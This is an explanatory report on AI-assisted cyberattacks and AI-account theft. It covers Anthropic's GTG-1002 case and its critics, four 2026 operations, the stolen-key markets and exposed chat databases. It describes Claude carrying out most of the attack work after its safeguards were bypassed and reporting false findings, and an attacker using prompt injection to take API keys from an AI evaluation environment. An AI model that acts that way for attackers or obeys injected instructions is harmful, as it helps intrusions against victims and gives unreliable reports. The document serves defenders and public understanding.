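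Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later confirmed that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Withholding indicators from the public can be reasonable, since publishing them also shows attackers how they were detected, but it leaves everyone outside these agreements unable to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since changed its practice somewhat. Its September 2026 threat report included indicators, and security experts largely welcomed the report, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

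Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Daniel Card, another security professional, said that many organisations cannot even prevent weak passwords or update their servers, and that attackers ruin these organisations with simple scripts.

Anthropic agrees about the tools, reporting that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source testing programs and put its own effort into connecting them. The company sees this as the alarming part, because others could copy an operation that needs no secret technology. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, thought the main danger was lost time. Familiar techniques can still succeed if attackers use them before a flaw is repaired, and he cited figures showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in equipment at the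 edge of their networks, while attackers could be exploiting well-known flaws on a large scale after a median of five.

Anthropic also suggested that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that. Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and it needed skilled people to build the framework. The campaign is better evidence that AI lets capable attackers do more with fewer people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes other groups taking up the approach.

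Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation in their own favour. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Some researchers and AI practitioners called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

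Anthropic does have interests in the case. The report recommends using AI for defence, which the company sells, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. LeCun's employer also had an interest, as it had released open-weight models. But the report embarrasses Anthropic by showing that its safeguards failed for up to two weeks and that its model made things up, details that a company inventing a story to advertise its product would probably have left out.

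TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats remarks by Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, and asked why the models gave them what they wanted 90% of the time. He misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it accepted. His broader doubt was reasonable in 2025, but the logs that OALABS Research studied weaken it, because the agents in them seldom objected even to an amateur's requests.

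Others wondered why Chinese spies would use an American service. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would do better to build something in-house, where no American company could watch. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity to send a message to Washington. No direct evidence supports this, and it is hard to reconcile with the group's efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent.

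A later discovery supports him. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held hackers' logs, attack scripts and source code stolen from victims. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reported that these Chinese operators had used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against governments and financial firms. Having a Chinese model evidently did not stop them from using an American one. The discovery is evidence from outside Anthropic that Chinese hackers use Claude Code in their attacks, though it cannot confirm what Anthropic wrote about GTG-1002, which was a different campaign.

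### Whether anyone else has confirmed the account

MITRE added the campaign to its catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry breaks Claude's actions down into more than two dozen standard techniques, such as scanning for flaws, using stolen accounts and copying data from databases. Defenders can use the entry to check whether their existing tools would detect each technique. It also supplies detail that djnn had found missing from the original report.

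However, the entry follows Anthropic's account closely and cites the same single source for every technique, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE is also slightly more cautious about who was responsible, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus", whereas Anthropic calls it state-sponsored.

Congress also relied on Anthropic's report. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) drew on it to describe the campaign when it wrote to Anthropic on 26 November to request the company's testimony. At the hearing, members of both parties treated the account as established. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack on American organisations. Anthropic had not said publicly that any victims were American, and Graham's written testimony referred only to "foreign governments and global companies".

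All four witnesses came from private companies, and no government agency confirmed the campaign at the hearing. Dale Strong, a Republican from Alabama, asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when attackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he was not familiar with the details. Another member wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one and offered to follow up.

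No victim confirms Anthropic's account in the hearing record or the press reports cited here. Organisations often keep quiet about break-ins, so this silence is only weak evidence against the account. But the company's own statements are still the only evidence for the number of intrusions, the identity of the attackers and Claude's share of the work.

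## State espionage and mass data theft in 2026

By the summer of 2026, other attackers were working much as GTG-1002 had, using software that assigned tasks to AI agents. Anthropic reviewed the operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and found spies, criminals and political activists using versions of this method. Some groups built the software themselves, and others downloaded public tools that do most of the same things.

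In four operations from Anthropic's September report, attackers with very different aims used Claude. One was a hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause.

| | Who | Apparent aim | Targets | Division of labour | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-aligned spies | Intelligence on Ukraine and drones | More than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European | People chose targets and adjusted the workflows; AI ran much of the rest | Email from at least eight organisations, drone software, 300,000 identity records |
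| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | Espionage and new software flaws | About 50 organisations | AI searched for flaws around the clock; people developed the tools and took part in break-ins | Student data, citizens' contact details |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminals | Extortion and resale | Companies, especially software providers | People set general goals; AI worked out the details | Data from about 200 clients of one provider |
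| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 organisations, mainly parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers | One person directed a set of agents | About 140,000 records, including political opinions |

Many of these targets kept the attackers out. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets, and Anthropic gives no total for how many the two espionage groups got into. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may have appeared only in the group's plans or scans.

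### Spying on Ukraine through drone makers and hotels

Anthropic considers GTG-20006 consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). The company identified one operator as a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

The group mostly targeted members of Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service. It took over WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also accessed people's live camera feeds.

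The group's other main interest was drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart, which revealed the parts list, the suppliers and details of a product the maker had not yet announced. This technical information may be more useful than the emails to an army that faces these drones.

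In one of the largest thefts, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. The theft had no obvious link to Ukraine, and Anthropic does not explain why the group wanted the data.

The best-corroborated part of the operation involved hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft (2026) described this part in July, six weeks before Anthropic's report, and attributed it to Storm-2945, its name for a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Guests who connected to an affected network could land on a phishing page or receive malware disguised as a browser or system update. On a Windows computer, the malware could record keystrokes, steal passwords and files, and turn on the microphone and camera.

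Microsoft found affected networks in several countries but did not yet know how the hackers had got into them. It suspected that they had reached a shared service, because the networks had equipment and management systems in common. This fits well with Anthropic's later finding that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Anthropic also found that the group had combined stolen guest information with data from people's devices to choose further targets.

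The accounts differ on whom the hackers were targeting. According to Microsoft, the security company ReliaQuest thought they were after the accounts of corporate travellers. Anthropic reported a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic was probably better placed to judge because it could see some of the group's planning. But both may be right, since a hotel network reaches all the hotel's guests, who could include drone manufacturers travelling on business.

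Microsoft gives less detail about AI's role. It wrote that AI had supported "a significant portion" of the operations, without saying how large a portion or how it knew. For one program, it cited the code's consistent style and detailed comments as signs that the author might have had AI help. It also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration, so its view of AI's role may rely partly on what they told it. But Microsoft studied the malware and the affected networks itself, so the hotel campaign, unlike GTG-1002's so far, has public confirmation from another company that the attacks took place.

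GTG-20006 also used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. This shifts the burden to defenders, because each new detection used to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic says capable attackers can now rebuild malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory", but it published no timings to show whether GTG-20006 did so.

### A student team that searched for new flaws

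GTG-10007 put much of its effort into finding flaws that nobody else knew about. Anthropic traced its Chinese-speaking operators to Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as computing undergraduates. CyberScoop reported that the two students ran the whole project, but Anthropic describes a larger team that shared tools and worked on several projects at once.

In its main project, the group examined a major security product that organisations install to detect intruders. Claude studied the program, suggested where it might be weak, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws this way. A similar project on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic does not say how many of these were real, and Claude had earlier reported false findings to GTG-1002.

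The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment in several governments' networks, but it is unclear whether any of those attempts succeeded. The confirmed damage is smaller than the research programme might suggest. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, gained the ability to alter a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

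Google has different evidence that AI can find new flaws. The zero-day exploit it reported in May came from criminals planning to attack many organisations at once. The exploit let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google worked with the tool's maker to deal with the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

Google did not think the criminals had used its own Gemini model, so it inferred AI's role from the finished code. It had "high confidence" that AI was involved because the code resembled a textbook, with long explanations and an invented severity score. A person could write that way, but an attacker has little reason to add a false rating to a private tool. The type of flaw is also consistent with AI use. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login check. Conventional scanning tools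 mostly look for crashes and mishandled input and tend to miss such contradictions, but a language model can sometimes find one by reading the code and inferring what the developer intended.

Google reported that state groups also used AI for hacking. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought this volume of work would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of its tools recorded what the agents learned about the target as they worked, so that they could decide what to try next. GTG-10007's agents kept similar records between sessions. Google did not report that the attack on the Japanese firm succeeded.

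It is less certain that GTG-10007 was spying for a government. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and part of it looks like intelligence work. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including American military and government contract notices, and another program summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. But Anthropic also found that the operators aimed their hands-on break-ins exclusively at victims in China. Chinese state hackers would not usually be expected to steal from Chinese companies. One of the students had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group may have been practising, or collecting exploits to sell or to show employers, though Anthropic offers no explanation.

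### Reaching hundreds of companies through one supplier

GTG-50014 is a label for several sets of criminals that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim paid. The suspected affiliates had their own tools and habits but followed the same general plan, which usually began with a stolen password or access key.

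One affiliate specialised in targeting companies that supply software to other companies. These suppliers often hold their clients' records, so one break-in can expose many organisations. After breaching one supplier, the affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's clients. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of session tokens, the data that keeps users logged in, from over 40 companies.

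Anthropic said AI agents performed "nearly all of the work" in this case, but did not say how it had measured this. A person still has to choose a supplier worth stealing from and persuade someone to pay.

Another breach of a software supplier exposed data from thousands of client organisations. The attacker used Claude to understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk. The same attacker broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected $2,000 from one and $5,000 from the other through bug bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

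The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. They accessed an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic describes several extortion attempts but no payments, so the operation's income is unknown.

Speed was the clearest gain. One attacker went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another breach took only hours from entry to bulk theft. However, ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts before these cases, and Anthropic does not compare the new times with the group's earlier ones, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from Claude.

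Some affiliates were careless. One French-speaking member who searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys left one of his own servers exposed. He also sold stolen payment cards through a website whose name imitated that of the French national police.

### One person's searchable list of political opponents

The French-speaking hacktivist known as GTG-50029 ran the campaign alone for a month in the spring of 2026, using stolen AI access keys. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, as well as companies that supplied their software. Anthropic did not name the political movement involved, and Martin points out that it did not describe the hacktivist's motives either.

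The most sensitive theft came from a platform for managing political campaigns. It contained approximately 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions. That exposure is permanent, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card. The hacktivist also took party membership and donor lists, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages from other victims. The database copies totalled 12 to 26 gigabytes, far less than the terabyte that the criminals took from one company.

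The hacktivist then built a search engine for exposing people. It combined the newly stolen records with tens of millions of rows of other data, including health identity numbers and information from breaches of justice systems. The site was on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs and visits a site, and anyone who found it could search by name for people linked to the movement. Others had already stolen much of this data, but putting it in one place and making it easy to search added to the harm.

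Claude helped write the search engine and an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. On another site, the hacktivist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would have let the hacktivist back in. At a media outlet, the hacktivist collected information from thousands of readers' browsers while looking for the editors' logins.

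Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. That fairly describes most of the break-ins, which relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated equipment. It is harder to reconcile with the WordPress exploit, which Anthropic calls the campaign's signature way of getting in.

### How much the attackers left to AI

In all four operations, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, but some supervised the steps in between more closely than others.

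Anthropic cites GTG-20006 as an example of growing autonomy because agents rebuilt its malware and scheduled programs kept collecting stolen files without anyone present. But a person made each targeting decision, and Anthropic places the group's break-ins in the middle of its range for autonomy, below those of the criminals and the hacktivist. The difference is probably due to what each attacker wanted, since a spy needs the mail of particular officials and loses a great deal if they notice, while a thief who will sell almost any customer data can let agents look for whatever is easiest to reach.

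Giving AI more autonomy did not always lead to more damage. Anthropic says that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. AI mainly lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible reward about the same, so attackers have more reason to go after targets they used to ignore. For example, if a small charity's data would sell for $500, few skilled criminals would spend a week stealing it. An AI agent that could do it overnight for $50 would make the theft worthwhile, and the charity probably has weaker defences than a bank.

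### Whether sophistication still reveals who is responsible

CyberScoop explains that investigators have long treated sophisticated attacks as a sign of a possible government role, and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Custom malware, new exploits and simultaneous break-ins required specialists whom few besides governments could afford. Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI can now do much of the specialists' work for anyone. In its view, state hackers and criminals now differ mainly in their goals.

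The hacktivist is the best example, because someone who saw only the custom tools, the new exploit and the 14 breached organisations might reasonably have suspected a well-funded team. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting online threats and now works at Google, compares this with the commercial spyware industry. Martin quotes him as saying that AI was giving people capabilities that used to belong to states and that they could never have built themselves.

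These cases offer less support for Anthropic's stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Midnight Blizzard was already one of the world's most capable hacking groups. ShinyHunters had a record of large thefts, and GTG-10007 included computing students, one of whom had experience at a security company. Anthropic has published little about the hacktivist's background. In the four operations, a few people did the work of many, but none clearly involved a beginner doing expert-level work. The cases are consistent with Cisco Talos's finding that an attacker's existing skill largely determines the results.

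Investigators also use other evidence. Microsoft attributed the hotel campaign to Midnight Blizzard because of technical similarities to the group's earlier operations, familiar phishing methods and the choice of victims. Anthropic relied on similar clues, including language, aliases and targets. AI may weaken some of these clues too, since it can write fluent Russian or French for anyone, but it does less to hide whom an attacker targets.

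### How common such operations are

Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and published no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so the cases do not show how many attackers use AI this way.

In a broader study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for "orchestration", meaning how they got AI to coordinate the parts of an attack, rather than for their technical skill. This supports the argument about sophistication with many more cases, but the study covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught.

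Google agrees with Anthropic that AI agents are taking a more active part in attacks. It examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Google found no apps containing it in its official store. Google also linked AI-assisted malware to suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. AI had added useless code to make these programs look harmless, including code in one program that checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

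Google also found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, to look things up and fix problems. Some asked for charts of who worked in a company's finance or security department, which would help them write convincing phishing messages. One attacker tried to find out which model of computer a particular person owned and asked for photographs of them using it. These requests save attackers time, but they involve much less automation than agents that run a break-in for hours.

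Microsoft has reported agent-driven attacks on cloud systems by another group, Storm-3168, which deleted victims' resources as well as searching for passwords.

OpenAI's reports contain much less about break-ins. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, lists eight case studies, mostly of scams and covert propaganda. One is titled "Cyber Special Operations", but it concerns a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister.

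In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese propaganda campaigns that attracted little attention. Fake accounts linked to one campaign claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI calls the claims "entirely false" and found no sign that they spread beyond X. OpenAI's October report was also about propaganda, by Russian and Iranian operators, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

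Hackers also use models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The attackers in the Mexican case and the amateur who breached 14 companies both did, and Microsoft thanked OpenAI for its help with the hotel investigation. OpenAI's choice of what to publish probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages, so no single provider would see the whole operation.

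A company that discloses more will look as if it has a bigger problem. Agranovich warned that press coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about these attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them. He thought companies would stop sharing such findings unless someone rewarded or required them to.

The four operations also do not show what the most capable AI could do for an attacker. All of them used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The absence of cases may mean that the safeguards work, but it may also mean that attackers had not yet tried very hard or had escaped detection.

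## Theft of AI accounts and access keys

Several of the attackers described so far used AI at someone else's expense. The hacktivist's month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, and the amateur who breached 14 companies used a stolen copy of Claude Code. Anthropic reports that some criminal groups now steal only access to AI. They often sell it through brokers, who supply discount resellers and other attackers.

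### What a stolen key or login is worth

A thief can sell stolen access or use it for large jobs that the owner pays for. The thief's activity also appears under the owner's name, which makes an attack harder to trace.

The bills can be very large because providers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, and many set no upper limit. Unit 42 has dealt with cases in which criminals connected an exposed key to a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. According to Unit 42, organisations are very unlikely to recover the money. Unit 42's parent company and Kirk's employer, Okta, both sell protection against this kind of theft, so they have a reason to publicise the worst cases.

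Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist also mixed their own requests in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic found both operations despite this cover.

An API key normally lets a program send new requests but doesn't give access to its owner's past chats with the chatbot. A stolen personal login can give access to those chats too. A thief who copies a session token doesn't need the password and can also skip any second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

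Most stolen logins come from infostealers, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and files from an infected device. Infostealers often arrive with something the user wanted; Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, mentions a victim who traced the infection to a pirated game. API keys are often easier to get because developers accidentally leave them in public code, mobile apps and websites.

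### Cheap access and what buyers risk

Much of the demand comes from ordinary programmers. Users in China cannot directly buy access to the leading American models, and people elsewhere find the official prices too high. Resellers known as "transfer stations" use accounts they control to pass customers' requests to the real service. The newsletter ChinaTalk found them selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price.

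Some resellers can sell access at a low price without stealing it, because they open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credits. One called Poison Claude used the $100 credits that Amazon offers new cloud customers. A mistake in its setup revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three unofficial services with the official ones and found evidence that some of the unofficial access was to a different model. Resellers can also read everything their customers send and receive through the service. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers collect customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. A programmer who pastes company code into such a service exposes it to the reseller, even if no one steals the programmer's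 login.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. Its software also copied customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which malware stayed on the buyer's computer, so when the buyer reset a compromised account, the thieves also received the new login. Anthropic does not say how many people either scheme affected.

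### The attacker who wanted an unreleased model

GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian-speaking attacker, first targeted hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

The attacker then turned to the AI industry, where its first known target was a company with an automated environment for evaluating AI. The attacker used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user. The attacker obtained the credentials held in the environment, including the company's working API keys for several AI providers, then switched to these keys and kept attacking the company and unrelated targets at the company's expense.

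A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 lost anything.

The attacker's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all of them failed.

Anthropic says the keys that GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole came from its customers' systems, and that neither broke into Anthropic's systems. The hacktivist found keys in software packages that their owners had made public. Even an AI company that protects its own servers may have little control over where customers leave their keys.

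### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' access keys to generate illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Some members built tools for getting around the safeguards on Microsoft's service, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them mostly to make sexual images, often of celebrities. The report doesn't describe anyone using the stolen access to break into other organisations, which suggests that a market for it would exist even without demand from hackers.

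The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. After the case became public in January 2025, some members blamed one another and others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Someone emailed the lawyers claiming that one resale service had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to them seem to have been members trying to shift the blame.

On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) asked for damages and an order to stop the group. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a civil case, and the court did not decide whether they were true when it issued the early order to seize the website.

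### How many chatbot logins infostealers have taken

Security companies count the AI accounts in data that infostealer operators sell or give away. *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (Hurley, 2026) reports IBM's figure for 2025. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) and SpyCloud (2026) cover the same year. *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (Antipov, 2026) describes a later SOCRadar study of companies. Okta examined a single batch of stolen data that criminals had released for free.

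| Source | Data from | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, reported by Hurley | 2025 | ChatGPT logins | 300,000 |
| SOCRadar | 2025 | Login records linked to OpenAI | 3.1 million |
| SpyCloud | 2025 | Logins and login cookies for AI tools | 6.2 million |
| SOCRadar, reported by Antipov | Published September 2026 | Records linked to AI services | Over 1 million |
| Okta | One batch, August 2026 | Anthropic session tokens | 561 |

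The first two figures differ by a factor of ten for the same year, partly because SOCRadar included developer accounts as well as ChatGPT, while IBM could not identify accounts that people open through a general login, such as a Google one. SOCRadar also counted records rather than people. Its whole dataset came from about 704,000 infected machines, so it averaged more than four OpenAI records per machine. SpyCloud's total covers many AI tools, and the company also collects data from phishing and breaches.

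These counts rose quickly after ChatGPT's release but have not risen steadily since. Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web* reported that the number of sets of stolen data with ChatGPT logins grew from 2,766 in December 2022 to 26,802 in May 2023. IBM's figure for 2025 was about the same as the year before. SOCRadar's quarterly total for AI and developer platforms fell from 953,000 to 553,000 during 2025, after police disrupted the most common infostealer, then recovered to 857,000 by the end of the year.

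AI accounts are a small part of what infostealers take. Infostealers took 1.7 billion logins of every kind in the first half of 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*). SOCRadar concluded that the malware copies whatever is on a machine and that buyers later search the stolen data for what they want. That may be changing, since Okta found that newer infostealers look specifically for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

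### Whether thieves read the chats

None of these figures counts chats that someone has read. A stolen login gives access to an account's chats only if it still works, and whoever has it may never look at them.

Many stolen logins no longer work. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens that Okta found, 164 had not expired when the data appeared online. Even those might have failed if, for example, an employer had locked the account or allowed logins only from its own network. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services across 5,871 infected machines. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) reports that buyers often complain of invalid or duplicated logins.

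The later SOCRadar study linked AI records to more than 80,000 company domains, but Antipov points out that this does not mean 80,000 breaches. SOCRadar looked more closely at 482 large companies and found 5,434 records belonging to about 1,500 work email addresses. An attacker with a login session that still worked could read any source code or contracts the employee had put into a chat, but the study does not show that this happened in every case.

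The clearest evidence that thieves use these logins came in August 2026, when Anthropic told some Claude users that someone had used stolen sessions to take over their accounts. The company signed them out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It said that if their usage allowance had seemed to refill and then drain while they were away, the theft was probably the reason. According to Paubox, Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts were affected or what the attacker did in them.

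The motive was apparently free use of Claude. The owner would be less likely to notice an intruder who only read old chats, because that would use none of the account's allowance. Ryan Anschutz of IBM compares the danger to a hacked business mailbox, where a criminal can watch a company's plans develop, though he gives no example of this happening with a chatbot.

Stolen accounts with valuable chats are also becoming easier to find. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a site where buyers can search for victims by job and employer. Someone looking for a lawyer's or an engineer's chats would no longer have to go through logs from thousands of infected machines.

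### Checking active sessions and securing an account

Anyone who may have an infostealer should remove it before changing passwords, because it can copy a new password or session as it did the old one. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) recommends that users then set a new password and a second login check on the email account they use for Claude, and sign out of it on other devices. They should next change important passwords saved in the browser, and only then add a payment card to Claude again.

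ChatGPT lists logged-in devices under Settings, Security, Active sessions, usually with an approximate location and the time of login. The list leaves out connected apps and the command-line version of Codex, and it is unavailable for accounts linked to an organisation's own login system. Users can log out of one session or all of them, though OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says logging out everywhere may take up to 30 minutes. OpenAI says that changing the password also ends all current sessions within 30 minutes.

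Claude has a similar list under Settings > Account, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*. Claude has no password of its own. Users log in through Google or an emailed link, so anyone who controls the email account can log back in. Users can view and delete Claude Code authorisations separately, under Settings > Claude Code. Perplexity, an AI search service, shows no list of devices but lets users sign out of all sessions at once, according to InternetUA's *Ваші чати з ChatGPT можуть читати хакери* (2026).

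An unfamiliar device in an account's list of logged-in devices is a reason to act, but the list can miss a thief. Someone who copies a session token continues a session that the owner started, so the thief's device may not appear as a separate entry. Logging out on all devices is therefore safer than checking the list for a suspicious one.

Logging out of a chatbot does not cancel API keys, so the owner of an exposed key should delete it and create a new one. Kirk also recommends setting a spending cap and restricting the key to known network addresses. A cap limits the bill if someone steals the key, but Unit 42 warns that a thief who gets into a developer's main account may be able to remove the cap and turn off the usage alerts.

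## Chat logs exposed by open databases, sharing links and breaches

A company that misconfigures a database or lets an intruder into its servers can expose the chats of thousands or millions of people at once, while a thief with a stolen login can read only one person's.

Press reports tend to call all of these events leaks, but some are much worse than others. In an exposure, outsiders could have read the chats, but often nobody knows whether anyone besides the researcher who reported the problem did. In an exploitation, there is evidence that someone hostile copied the chats or used their contents. The biggest numbers mostly come from exposures.

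### Databases that anyone could read

302.ai sells access to models from many companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, through a single service. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that its researchers had found 17.6 million of the company's files in publicly accessible online storage. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), images, video and audio made up about 98% of the 22.72 terabytes of data. The rest included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the answers, the time and the model used. The storage also held more than 26,000 compressed archives of conversation summaries and files users had attached.

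Some of the logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Tech Times UK's fuller account describes only some of the 144,000 logs as containing personal information, although the publication at first implies that all of them did. Several logs came from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll maker, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

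Cybernews thought the company had probably left the storage open by accident. The files went offline after the researchers got in touch, but it is unclear how long they had been accessible. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them. This is only mildly reassuring, because usually only the storage's owner can see who has opened a file.

A larger exposure involved Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with more than 50 million users that also passes messages to other companies' models. An independent researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users (*Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*). The cause was a mistake in how the app used Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps. The exposed data included users' complete chat histories and the names they had given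 the chatbot. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the chats included discussions of illegal activities and requests for help with suicide.

The totals come from Harry, who copied and analysed only a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 each. By his totals, the full database would average about 12 per user, so the figures are at least roughly consistent.

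Harry told the app's maker, Codeway, about the problem on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly fixed it in all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* says the database may have been open for a long time before then. Harry also built a tool to look for the same mistake and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.

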